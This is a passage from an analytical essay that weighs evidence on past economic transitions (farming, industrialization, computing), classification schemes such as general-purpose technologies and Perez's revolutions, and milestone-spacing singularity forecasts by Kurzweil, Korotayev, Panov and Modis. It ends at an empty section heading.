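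Studies of shorter periods do find surges of this kind. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, compared radiocarbon dates with skeletons from European cemeteries, where a high proportion of young people indicates high fertility. Both sources showed faster growth after farming arrived, but in the radiocarbon record growth turned to decline within centuries. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* used 5,263 dates from 1,330 sites in the central Mediterranean and found that activity began to rise about 8,100 years ago, peaked about 7,500 years ago and then declined for roughly a thousand years. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* found that the growth rate on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed considerably about a century after the earliest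 evidence of rice farming.

Ben Garfinkel, who doubts that growth followed a single accelerating curve, has used regional surges like these as evidence of separate jumps. The surges support his view because they came at different dates in different places, each after farming began there. But farming reached Europe and Japan from elsewhere, often with migrants, so these cases show what happened when it arrived and are not independent inventions.

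Genetic evidence is also divided. *What We Owe the Future* cites a finding that population grew five times as fast after the invention of farming as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. This is a clear acceleration, but far smaller than Hanson's 280-fold jump, which is measured against the average for the whole hunting era. *Major Population Expansion of East Asians Began before Neolithic Time* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2011) concludes from mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, that the main expansion in East Asia started before farming. Population growth there may have encouraged people to farm, whereas the usual explanation is that farming caused the growth.

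Farming eventually supported far more people than foraging could, but the evidence for a single jump in the growth rate when farming began is much weaker. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* similarly concludes that farming's effect on growth is hard to detect until the middle of the past 12,000 years.

### The health of early farmers

Women in farming communities had more children. *When the world's population took off* estimates, from cemeteries in many regions, that the move to farming added about two births per woman. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports a much larger rise for the Levant, from 4.5 births to 10.

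Zahid and colleagues calculated that, at the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, 4.11 births per woman produce growth of 0.04% a year and 4.15 births produce twice that. By the same reasoning, if death rates had stayed the same, two more births per woman, or 6.11, would have produced growth of about 1.5% a year, enough to multiply a population more than a thousandfold in 500 years. Actual growth was far slower, so deaths must have risen nearly as much as births.

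Skeletons suggest that early farmers often lived in poor conditions. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 adult skeletons of foragers and farmers from central and southeast Europe. The first farmers had grown poorly as children, and body size took some 6,000 years to recover. Short people may have inherited their height, so *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compared bones with DNA from the same individuals. Relative to earlier foragers, the first European farmers were nearly 4 cm shorter than expected from their genes. The pattern varies between regions and height is only a partial measure of welfare, but there is little sign that farming made the average person better off.

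### The start and spread of industry

Mechanized spinning, iron smelted with coke and improved steam engines came into use together in Britain in the later eighteenth century. Manufacturers in Belgium, France, Germany and the United States then bought, copied or adapted the machines, and Japan followed after 1868. The spread is still incomplete, since about a quarter of the world's workers farm for a living.

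Before industry, more food meant more surviving children, who had to share the same land, so income per head fell back. Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, argues that this pattern no longer applied after about 1750. Farmers learned to get so much more from each acre that land stopped being a serious limit, and output grew too fast for population to absorb the gains. Later, birth rates fell as incomes rose, whereas under the old pattern they would have risen.

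Mokyr gives two further reasons for slow growth before 1750. Towns and regions that grew rich from trade were targets for armies and tax collectors, and gains from better markets would eventually have run out anyway. Inventors also knew little about why their techniques worked. Water power, for example, improved slowly for almost two thousand years, then rapidly in the eighteenth century, when engineers began to study it with systematic experiments and mathematics.

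On this account, farming sped up growth because more food led to more people, while industry raised incomes because that link had weakened. An explanation of one transition therefore does not apply to the other.

### The dispute over the name "Industrial Revolution"

Economic historians now think British growth rose more gradually than the sharp increase they once dated to the 1780s. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that output per head grew by about 1.1% a year from 1780 to 1801 and by 1.6% from 1801 to 1831. Nicholas Crafts reduced these figures to about 0.35% and 0.5% in 1985, and Knick Harley had already made a similar reduction for industrial output. Earlier estimates had given too much weight to cotton, which grew very fast but was a small part of the economy.

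Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later extended the record back to 1270. Their *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015) estimates that output per head grew by about 0.2% a year in England from 1270 to 1700 and about 0.5% a year in Britain from 1700 to 1870. England was therefore growing before it industrialized, and growth then sped up modestly over many decades. Workers gained even more slowly. Charles Feinstein calculated in 1998 that the living standards of British working-class families rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

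These figures look little like Hanson's 60-fold jump because his rate is for total world product, which grew by about 5% a year only from 1950 to 1973. By then, world population was growing by almost 2% a year and many countries were catching up by adopting existing technology. Britain never sustained a rate close to 5% while industrializing.

Rondo Cameron argued in *The Industrial Revolution: A Misnomer* (1982) that historians should stop using the term "industrial revolution". He thought "revolution" implies a sudden break, whereas the technical changes had long histories and the economy changed gradually. He also objected that the term makes Britain's experience the standard for other countries, although several industrialized by different routes.

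Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson answered this kind of argument in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992). They argued that national averages hide how much changed. Growth was concentrated in regions such as Lancashire, where whole communities moved into new kinds of work. Trades such as metalworking, which historians had counted as traditional and stagnant, had also adopted new methods and products. Output estimates relied heavily on records of men's occupations and missed much of the work of women and children, on which the new industries depended.

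Crafts and Harley replied the same year that slow overall growth was compatible with a revolution in particular industries, and that they had never denied the large movement of workers out of farming. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Berg and Hudson have good reasons to keep calling the change a revolution, since work, family life and the location of industry changed deeply within a few generations. But those reasons do not help a forecaster who lists industrialization among past transitions because of its growth rate. The revised growth figures matter more there, and they show an acceleration that began slowly and took more than a century to reach most of the world.

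### Computing and productivity

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour in American business grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, as computers spread through offices and factories.

American productivity growth then rose to about 3% a year from 1995 to 2004. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, attributed about two-thirds of the speed-up in the late 1990s to making and using information technology. The effect was temporary, and growth fell back to about 1.5% a year between 2005 and 2019, then averaged about 2% until 2025. Even between 1995 and 2004, productivity grew little faster than it had between 1947 and 1973, when few firms owned a computer.

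World figures show no lasting rise in growth either. World output has grown by 3% to 4% a year since 1973, more slowly than in the two decades before, and it grew by a little over 3% in 2025. At that rate it doubles in a little over 20 years, compared with Hanson's figure of 15. Part of the slowdown comes from slower population growth, and growth might have been lower still without computers. But a transition on the scale of farming or industry should be visible in the unadjusted figures.

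Mokyr thinks the official figures miss much of what computing has achieved. National accounts suited what he calls a "wheat-and-steel economy", but they measure free online services and rapid improvements in quality badly. He argues that the error is growing, so measured productivity is a poor guide to the pace of invention. The error is real but probably too small to hide a new growth mode. Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that American output would have been nearly $3 trillion a year higher if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004, far more than most estimates of the value of free digital services. He also found that the slowdown affected dozens of countries, whether or not they used information technology heavily.

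Measurement errors also affect the older transitions. Mokyr's main example is William Nordhaus's finding that official prices greatly understated the fall in the price of artificial light. Most of that fall happened long before computers. An author who corrects recent growth for new and better goods should do the same for the nineteenth century, as De Long tried to do. Correcting both periods raises growth in each, so it does less to set computing apart than correcting recent growth alone.

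Timing is a better reason for caution. Economists who class computing as a general-purpose technology expect its benefits to arrive only after firms have reorganized their work around it. The benefits of industrialization were similarly slow to arrive. In 1801, a generation after the first cotton mills, Britain's output per head was growing by less than half a percent a year, and there was almost nothing unusual in the figures for the world. Computing could still produce a lasting acceleration, but it cannot yet serve as a third past case.

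### The likeness between farming and industry

If computing is left out, the two remaining transitions, farming and industry, were each followed by faster long-run growth in world product. The doubts about early farmers and about British growth do not undermine this similarity, because they concern when growth sped up, by how much and why. But both transitions were put on the list because growth sped up after them, so the similarity cannot show that they form a kind.

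Two other similarities are more informative. Each transition allowed the same area of land to support more people. What We Owe the Future gives a typical density of 0.1 people per square kilometre for hunter-gatherers, 0.6 for farmers and 20 since industrialisation, though the first figure is highly uncertain. Each transition also brought a surge in population that later faded. In the European and Mediterranean studies, the surge after farming lasted a few centuries, and world population growth has been slowing since the 1960s. But early farmers' numbers stopped rising when deaths caught up with births, whereas the recent slowdown comes mainly from smaller families.

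Some writers think that the industrial transition belongs in a class of its own. In a short 2010 essay, the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the singularity has already happened, in the long nineteenth century, and was over by the end of 1918. He listed features that people expect of a future singularity and found each of them in that period. Technology developed in ways that even brilliant people could not foresee, and railways and telegraphs overcame old limits of distance. Markets and bureaucracies became vast systems for processing information, and they operated without regard for people.

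De Long (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agreed and added an argument from economic history. Before 1800, he wrote, the economy changed so little in a century that a historian needed a span of perhaps 500 years to see a difference. Since about 1750, economic change has been fast enough to drive the rest of history. Farming does not meet this standard, because domestication was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime.

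Shalizi calls his idea a "semi-crank pet notion", and his checklist is loose enough that a determined critic could fit other periods to it. De Long's point about pace is stronger. He divides the transformation into two stages, from 1750 to 1870 and from 1870 to 2010, which places computing late in the second stage rather than at the start of a new transformation. A forecaster who accepts this account has only one transition to work with, and so cannot project an interval between transitions or a ratio between jumps.

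## Concepts proposed to cover them all

Two or three cases cannot support much of a rule, so a forecaster has reason to look for a larger class that includes farming, industry and computing. Economists and historians have proposed several such classes, and biologists have argued for three decades over a similar list of their own. The proposals differ on which events belong, what causes them and whether past events help predict the next one.

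### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a 1992 working paper, published as a journal article in 1995. They meant a technology that spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts steam power with a better bread oven, which only makes bakers more productive. The inventors of a general-purpose technology and its users encourage each other's work. Better computer chips, for example, make it worthwhile to write new software, which enlarges the market for better chips.

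Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar (2005), in *Economic Transformations*, applied the idea to the past 10,000 years and listed 24 such technologies. Eight came before 1400, from the domestication of plants to the waterwheel. The other 16 include printing, electricity and the Internet. The list splits the agricultural revolution into the domestication of plants and the domestication of animals, and the industrial revolution into the factory system, the steam engine, the railway and several more. A forecaster who uses this list is therefore counting technologies, several of which may belong to one transition. Thirteen of the 24 date from 1750 to 2000, or about one every 19 years, so extrapolating the list would give another within a few decades.

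The economic historian Alexander Field thinks the category is too loose. In *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), he observed that the cotton gin had one purpose and arguably large effects on productivity, whereas the felt-tipped pen has many uses and hardly any effect. He also doubted that the histories of steam, electricity and information technology are similar enough to justify a common category.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, answered with a stricter test. A general-purpose technology must develop together with the technologies that support it, make many other inventions possible, and lead to changes in the economy and often in politics and society. It must also have no close substitutes, have uses across much of the economy, and start out crude and improve over time. The felt-tipped pen fails this test because other pens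 do the same job. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey accept that some technologies will be borderline cases, but point out that economists usefully distinguish monopolies from competitive industries even though the number of firms varies continuously.

This answers the complaint about pens better than the complaint about histories. Bekar and colleagues group steam, electricity and computers together by pointing to the six features that define the class. Mill's question about white things was whether the members of a class share anything beyond what defines it. The most useful similarity for a forecaster would be a common effect on growth, and Bekar and colleagues deny that there is one. They left such effects out of the definition so that economists could investigate them instead of assuming them. Lasers meet the definition, since astronomers, shops and hospitals all use them, but they fitted easily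 into existing ways of working and caused no visible disruption to the economy as a whole.

Some early models implied that general-purpose technologies have a common effect on growth, which first slows while firms adapt to the new technology and then surges. In 2011, Carlaw and Lipsey built a different model, in which several of these technologies exist at once and no one can foresee how useful each will become. In repeated simulations, they found no consistent link between the arrival of a technology and faster or slower growth, because the effects of technologies at different stages usually offset one another. Growth still depended on new general-purpose technologies, and it slowed and eventually stopped when none arrived.

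The historical evidence is similarly mixed. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2004) estimated that steam added little to British growth before 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. Even in the later nineteenth century, steam added only about a third of a percentage point a year to labour productivity growth, compared with about 0.6 points from information technology between 1995 and 2005. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999) traced a surge in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to factories redesigned around electric power. But *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou 2014) compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost from electricity.

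Technologies are also hard to date, which makes it harder to predict when the next one will arrive. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, dated the electrical era in the United States to 1894–1930 and the era of information technology to 1971 onwards. Bekar and colleagues call such dates somewhat arbitrary, since inventors still depend on electricity. They think the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but did not become one at any definite moment. The date of that entry is therefore uncertain by 40 years, twice the average gap between entries since 1750.

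The length of the list is uncertain too. In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents to test whether electricity belongs on it. They found that later patents citing electrical inventions came from a narrower range of industries than those citing chemical inventions, and concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions. Bekar and colleagues replied that a patent for a radio or a washing machine need not cite any electrical invention, although neither works without electricity. This is a good objection to the test, but Bekar and colleagues also argue that evidence can generally prove that a technology belongs to the class but not that it doesn't. If so, adding entries to the list will be easier than removing them.

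### Technological revolutions and long waves

In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (2009), the economist Carlota Perez defines a technological revolution as a set of connected breakthroughs that can transform the rest of the economy. For example, oil, cars and mass production form one revolution because each created demand for the others. Perez counts five revolutions since the 1770s and gives each a symbolic opening event.

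| Revolution | Opening event | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanized cotton and water power | Arkwright's mill at Cromford, 1771 | – |
| Steam and railways | Trial of the *Rocket* locomotive, 1829 | 58 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh, 1875 | 46 |
| Oil, cars and mass production | First Model T Ford, 1908 | 33 |
| Information technology | Intel's first microprocessor, 1971 | 63 |

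This series does not include farming, and what is usually called the industrial revolution makes up only its first one or two members. Perez describes the spread of each revolution as a surge with two halves. For two or three decades, investors invest heavily in the new industries, usually until a bubble bursts. Growth is uneven during this half, and laws, schools and other institutions still suit the previous technologies. Once these institutions have adapted, two or three decades of steadier prosperity follow. The whole surge takes about 50 or 60 years, and by then the technologies are mature and investors are looking for new ones.

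A sixth revolution 50 to 60 years after the microprocessor would begin between 2021 and 2031. The gaps in the table vary more than that, and the shortest would give a start date of 2004 and the longest 2034. Perez has argued that the prosperous half of the information-technology surge is still to come, which would make this surge unusually long. The theory does not imply that a sixth surge would be faster than the other five or would permanently raise growth.

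Other authors divide the same period differently. Robert Gordon counts three industrial revolutions, while Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee describe two machine ages, so computing is the fifth, third or second in the series, depending on the scheme. In *Technological Revolutions* (2022), Perez and Murray Leach set out criteria for identifying the revolutions and compare the resulting list with those of other schools. The criteria concern how technologies are connected and how deeply they change the economy, both of which are matters of judgement.

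The idea of surges lasting half a century goes back to the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev, who in the 1920s reported waves of about that length in prices, wages and trade. He had removed the long-term trend from his figures and smoothed what was left with a nine-year moving average. In 1927, his colleague Eugen Slutsky showed that this kind of averaging can create waves in random data. He added up random lottery numbers in overlapping groups and got a curve that closely resembled the British business cycle. Simon Kuznets raised another difficulty in 1940, when he asked why major innovations should come in clusters half a century apart instead of in a steady stream.

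Later tests have not settled the matter. *Phases of Economic Growth, 1850–1973* (1987), by Solomos Solomou, examined output in the leading economies and rejected the existence of Kondratiev waves. In 2010, Andrey Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel reported detecting a wave of 52 or 53 years in the growth of world output between 1870 and 2007. However, those 137 years are long enough for only about two and a half such waves, and they include two world wars and the Great Depression, each of which could look like part of a cycle.

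Perez distinguishes her surges, which concern how technologies and institutions develop, from regular waves in output. Solomou's result therefore does not refute her theory, but the theory also cannot be tested in the most obvious way, by looking for such waves. The remaining evidence for a 50-year rhythm is mainly the opening events, which Perez selected herself.

### The parallel dispute over major evolutionary transitions

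In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed a list of events that made life more complex. *Social evolution and the what, when, why and how*, a later editorial, describes them as eight rare and transformative events. They are the enclosure of replicating molecules in compartments, the linking of genes into chromosomes, the genetic code, cells with nuclei, sex, many-celled organisms, colonies such as those of ants, and human societies with language.

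Maynard Smith and Szathmáry grouped these events for two reasons. One, as *Time for a revision?* explains, was that things which could reproduce independently before a transition could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole afterwards. A liver cell, for example, descends from cells that lived alone, but it cannot found a new line of free-living cells. The other reason was that transitions changed how living things store and pass on information. Many-celled organisms fit the reproduction criterion. The genetic code and human language fit the information criterion, although language did not merge people into a single organism.

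McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The Miscellaneous Transitions in Evolution*, argued that no single principle underlies the list. They suspect that biologists choose transitions that led to humans because of an intuition that humans are special. With two criteria available, an author can usually find a reason to include an event that already seems important.

Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell similarly argued in 2016 that the transitions are not a natural kind and that the list omits events of comparable importance. One example is the rise of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, which changed the conditions for most other life but did not combine organisms into larger ones. *Time for a revision?* largely accepts both criticisms.

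Biologists have repaired the concept mainly by narrowing it. Richard Michod and others keep only "transitions in individuality", in which separate organisms become parts of a new one. This excludes the genetic code and, on most readings, human societies. In 1997 David Queller had already divided the remaining cases into unions of similar units, such as the cells of an animal, and unions of different ones, such as the bacterium that became part of a larger cell. Related cells share a genetic interest in cooperating, while unrelated partners must each offer something the other lacks.

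In the mechanism proposed for the narrower class, individuals first form a group, natural selection then favours cooperation and reduces conflict within it, and the members divide up the work until none can live alone. Biologists can test this mechanism on many independent cases, since many-celled life evolved at least 25 times and insect colonies with sterile workers evolved repeatedly. William Hughes and colleagues tested it in 2008 with data on 267 species of bees, wasps and ants. In all eight lineages that had independently evolved sterile workers, the ancestral females had mated with only one male, which makes sisters closely related and gives workers more reason to help raise them.

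From these results, a biologist can say which kinds of animals are likely to evolve colonies, but not when the next colony will appear. The original list covered more of life's history but supported fewer predictions about new cases.

A similar repair to the list of technological transitions would define the class by a mechanism, even if some familiar members dropped out. One candidate is the "invention of a new method of invention", which *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) describes as the essence of the first industrial revolution and more important than its immediate effect on productivity. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) treats such methods as a class and gives the compound microscope as an example. Such a method makes research cheaper or more productive, so it can raise growth for a long time. Industry would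 belong to the class, and computing might, because researchers use computers to analyse data and simulate experiments. Farming probably would not, because although it let more people live on the same land, and some of them became inventors, it was not itself a method of invention.

### Thresholds of rising complexity

The historian David Christian, a founder of big history, places human transitions in a much longer series. He counts eight thresholds: the Big Bang, the first stars, the heavier chemical elements, the Earth and solar system, life, human beings with their ability to accumulate knowledge, farming, and the modern industrial world. At each threshold, existing ingredients combine under favourable conditions to form something more complex with new properties. Computing is part of the eighth threshold. In *Origin Story* (2018), Christian adds a sustainable world order as a possible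 ninth.

His account of favourable conditions is very general. Stars formed through gravity and farming through people's choices about plants, so an explanation of one does not apply to the other. The dates do not provide a rule for predicting the next threshold either. Suppose humans appeared 200,000 years ago, farming 11,000 years ago and modern industry 250 years ago. The gap between farming and industry is then about 6% of the gap between humans and farming, and applying the same ratio again would put the next threshold around 2390. But the gap between humans and farming is only about 0.005% of the gap between life and humans, and that ratio would have put the next threshold about six months after industry.

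Christian's series would be stronger if someone could measure the complexity that is supposed to rise. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has proposed measuring the rate at which energy flows through each kilogram of a thing. His figures, in watts per kilogram, are about 0.0002 for the Sun, 2 for an animal's body, 15 for a human brain and 50 for modern society, which is the expected order. However, a 2,000-watt kettle that weighs two kilograms when full uses 1,000 watts per kilogram, and few people would call a kettle more complex than a brain. Chaisson intends his measure to show a broad trend and allows for exceptions, but to set exceptions aside, a forecaster again needs an independent sense of what counts as complex.

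Mathematicians define the complexity of a text as the length of the shortest computer program that would print it. By this measure, a page of random letters is more complex than a page of Shakespeare, because random letters have no pattern that would shorten the program. Other measures count a system's types of parts or its levels of organization, and they can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. The physicist Theodore Modis avoided some of these difficulties by inferring complexity from the timing of events, but his measure depends on which events he chose.

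### Computing in each class

The forecast based on computing depends heavily on how one classifies it. The last row below assumes that computing is the start of a new growth mode, although growth so far does not show one. It applies Hanson's earlier jumps, of about 60-fold and 280-fold, to an economy that doubles every 15 years.

| Class | Place of computing | The next member | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
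| General-purpose technologies | Two of 24 entries, the computer and the Internet | Within a few decades | No particular change |
| Perez's revolutions | The fifth of five | Between 2021 and 2031 if surges last 50 to 60 years | Better and worse decades, with no lasting change |
| Big-history thresholds | Part of the eighth | No date | No figure |
| Methods of invention | A member, if it makes research more productive | No date | Faster, by an unknown amount |
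| Growth modes | The start of a new mode | Computing is itself the next member | Output doubles every three weeks to three months |

A year after the change, world output would be about 3% larger if growth continued at its recent rate, but 16 times as large if output doubled every three months. The difference between these forecasts does not come from any new fact about computers.

A technology can belong to several of these classes at once. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. They expect it to raise productivity, but slowly, because businesses have taken a long time to adopt important technologies. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, also treats AI as an emerging general-purpose technology, whose effects would normally spread gradually. He adds that it could become a "revolutionary technology",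 a rarer and more consequential class, if it eventually replaces human labour.

Domesticated plants and animals also belong to two classes, since they are on the list of general-purpose technologies and mark the start of Hanson's farming mode. A rough way to combine the classes is to count the domestication of plants and of animals as one episode, and the steam engine and the factory system as another, which shortens the list from 24 to 22. Two of those 22, or one in eleven, came with a change of growth mode. Someone who knew only that computing was on the list might put the chance of it coming with such a change at one in eleven, and then lower it because world growth has not risen as computers have spread.

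However, the proportion depends on how long the list is. Some economists recognize only steam, electricity and information technology as general-purpose technologies. On their list, computing has two predecessors, and one of them, steam, came with a change of growth mode, so the starting figure rises from one in eleven to one in two. Joel Mokyr's broader class of "macroinventions" includes spectacles, the mechanical clock and the bicycle, and would lower the figure below one in eleven.

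## Forecasts from the spacing of milestones

Some forecasters avoid the question of which class computing belongs to. They list the most important events of the past, of whatever type, as milestones and work only with their dates. Farming, industry and computing are a few of the twenty or thirty milestones in such a list, alongside events such as the first mammals and the invention of writing. The gaps between milestones get shorter towards the present, and the forecasters extrapolate that trend.

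### Kurzweil's charts

Kurzweil published the best-known charts of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near*. The first, *Countdown to Singularity*, plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. If the industrial revolution began 225 years ago and the next event came 125 years later, its point is at 225 on the horizontal axis and 125 on the vertical axis. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

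Kurzweil chose the events on this chart himself, mostly from scientific journals. They range from the earliest traces of life to the computer. A second chart plots fifteen other lists, from sources such as the astronomer Carl Sagan and the American Museum of Natural History, and their points also lie near a line.

Most of the fifteen lists came from the research of Theodore Modis, who wrote in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer had sent him a list without dates, and Modis added the dates himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and he made a further one by combining the others. Kurzweil also plotted this combined list separately.

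### Korotayev's curve

In 2003, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov divided 1 by each gap in a list of this kind. A gap of 125 years becomes a rate of 0.008 milestones a year, or 0.8 a century. The resulting chart is Kurzweil's turned upside down and contains the same information, but a rising rate is easier to compare with familiar growth curves.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied this step to Modis's combined list. Like Kurzweil, he began with the Milky Way instead of the Big Bang, which left 27 milestones ending with the Internet. He then looked for the end date at which a simple curve would fit the rates best, and found:

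rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year and the rate is in milestones per year. In 1829, 200 years before the end date of 2029, the rate is 2.054/200, or about one milestone every 97 years. In 29 CE, 2,000 years before the end date, it is about one every 974 years. Korotayev rounds these to one per century and one per millennium. At any date, the wait for the next milestone is slightly less than half the time left until 2029.

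The table compares some of the gaps in the list with the gaps that the formula gives.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next, in the list | Years to the next, on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stone tools | 2,200,000 | 1,645,000 | 1,071,000 |
| Earliest burials | 105,700 | 69,900 | 51,500 |
| Farming | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Zero and decimals | 1,440 | 901 | 715 |
| Renaissance and printing | 539 | 314 | 277 |
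| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, cars and aircraft | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| DNA structure, transistor and nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |

The calculation does not use the names of the events. One published version of the list dates farming to 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire to 11,000 years ago, while another swaps the two dates. Korotayev considers the first version a misprint, but both versions give the same curve. The calculation also gives farming no more weight than the first orangutan, another entry on the list.

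### Why the curve is hyperbolic

Korotayev's curve is hyperbolic, with a B of 1 in Roodman's equation, although Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential. On the curve, the rate of milestones rises tenfold in the 1,800 years from 29 CE to 1829, tenfold again in the 180 years to 2009, and again in the 18 years to 2027. If the growth were exponential, each tenfold increase would take equally long.

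The milestones form a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic, as in Kurzweil's first chart. If the horizontal axis shows dates on a linear scale, they curve steeply upward.

The forecast depends on whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic. Kurzweil expects growth rates to stay finite, but the straight line on his chart, if extended, reaches an infinite rate within a few decades. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil drew a hyperbola a few pages later to explain the mathematical meaning of "singularity", without noticing that his own milestones followed one. Kurzweil never calculated an end date from the milestones, so his date of around 2045 must rest on other evidence.

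### How well the milestones fix the date

Korotayev reports an R² of 0.999, so the curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates. Individual gaps fit much less closely than this suggests. The gap after the first stone tools, for example, is about 50% longer in the list than on the curve. R² remains high because the fit uses logarithms and the gaps range from 45 years to 6 billion, so a 50% error is tiny compared with the differences between entries.

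For the same reason, a high R² is weak evidence for a particular end date. Moving the date from 2029 to 2049 lengthens the time from farming to the end of the curve by less than 0.2%, and the time from earlier milestones by even less. Only the last few milestones are recent enough to distinguish the two dates. With the rest of the formula unchanged, an end date of 2049 still gives an R² of 0.999, and 2100 gives 0.998.

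Korotayev takes the pattern seriously mainly because it also appears in a second list. Panov compiled twenty "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc, from entirely different sources and without knowing of Modis's work. Only one event, the origin of life four billion years ago, has the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov seven, with little correspondence between them. Yet the best-fitting curve for Panov's list is almost the same as the one for Modis's, with 1.886 in place of 2.054 and an end date of 2027.

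This agreement makes it unlikely that the curve depends on one author's errors, though two authors can share habits in choosing events. The close agreement on the date is less impressive, because both lists have a milestone in 1950 and the next one in 1991 (Panov) or 1995 (Modis). If each gap is about half the time left at its start, a gap of 41 or 45 years after 1950 implies an end date between about 2030 and 2040, regardless of the milestones in the previous four billion years.

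The fitting method also affects the date. Panov assumed that each period was shorter than the previous one by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67, and concluded that the rate would become infinite in 2004. Korotayev used the same list with a different method and got 2027.

Other authors have arrived at different dates. The American historian Henry Adams calculated in 1909 that the acceleration of history would reach its limit in 1921, or in 2025 by a second method. In 2001 Sergey Grinchenko put the limit at 1981 and described the years since as a period of slowing change.

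### Why Korotayev expects a slowdown

Korotayev thinks 2029 marks a turning point after which change will slow. He does not expect an infinite rate that year, or even a burst of invention. His main evidence is world population, which followed a curve of the same form, reaching infinity in 2026, until growth fell below the curve in the early 1970s. He believes the rate of milestones has begun to fall below its curve in the same way, and cites studies that report slower economic and scientific growth in recent decades.

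The comparison would be weak if the two curves shared only their shape, so Korotayev reports calculations by Alexey Fomin. Fomin found that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, and that the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. This would make the rate of milestones proportional to population, which Kremer's feedback between population and invention could explain.

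Human population growth could explain the curve for the period in which humans have existed, but not why the same curve fits the first mammals or the first flowering plants. It also does not yet imply a slowdown. World population has more than doubled since the early 1970s and is still growing, so if the rate of milestones depended on population, it should still be rising, though more slowly than the hyperbola requires.

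### Modis's measure of complexity

Modis began with similar dates but wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected 302 dates from thirteen lists. He sorted them into time bins that became wider further back in the past, and chose the widths so that each bin contained one cluster of dates. This choice affected the spacing he later measured. The peak of each cluster became the date of one of 28 "canonical" milestones.

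He then defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. By this definition, an event is more important if it changes more, or if a longer period passes before anything comparable happens. He also assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, which gives:

complexity added = importance / gap

Since importance is the same for every milestone, it only sets the unit. The complexity each milestone adds is therefore 1 divided by the gap to the next one, which is the same as Panov's rate. The figures in Modis's tables confirm this. He forecasts that the Internet will add 0.0265 units of complexity, with 38 years until the next milestone, and 1 divided by 38 is about 0.026.

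On this measure, the industrial revolution added two and a half times as much complexity as the Renaissance because the next milestone came two and a half times as soon, after 125 years instead of 314. Modis did not measure anything else about the two periods, such as the number of occupations or the size of trading networks. An event's complexity also depends on what happens later, so if the next milestone comes 28 years after the Internet instead of 38, the Internet's contribution rises by more than a third.

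Panov's approach implies a different meaning for 1 divided by the gap between milestones. If every milestone adds one level of complexity, as Korotayev explains, this number is the speed at which complexity grows. For Modis, it is the amount of complexity that one milestone adds. Getting a speed from his figures requires dividing by the gap again, so halving the gap would make complexity grow four times as fast instead of twice as fast. One cannot tell from the dates which interpretation is right.

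Modis defends the assumption that milestones are equally important by saying that he included only the greatest events. He expects the differences in importance among them to be small compared with the average. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he calls the assumption a simplification and the whole method a heuristic, but still considers the assumption defensible because each milestone changed how humans developed afterwards.

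A gradual change in importance over time would be a problem, though random differences would matter little. If recent entries were on average half as important as older ones, they could come twice as often without each adding more complexity. Modis needs the average to stay the same from the first stars to the Internet, but he has no separate measure of importance to check this.

His definition is also open to question. He calls it intuitively obvious that an event is more important if the next one takes longer to arrive, but a new method of invention might be important because it brings the next milestone sooner.

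### The choice of a bell-shaped curve

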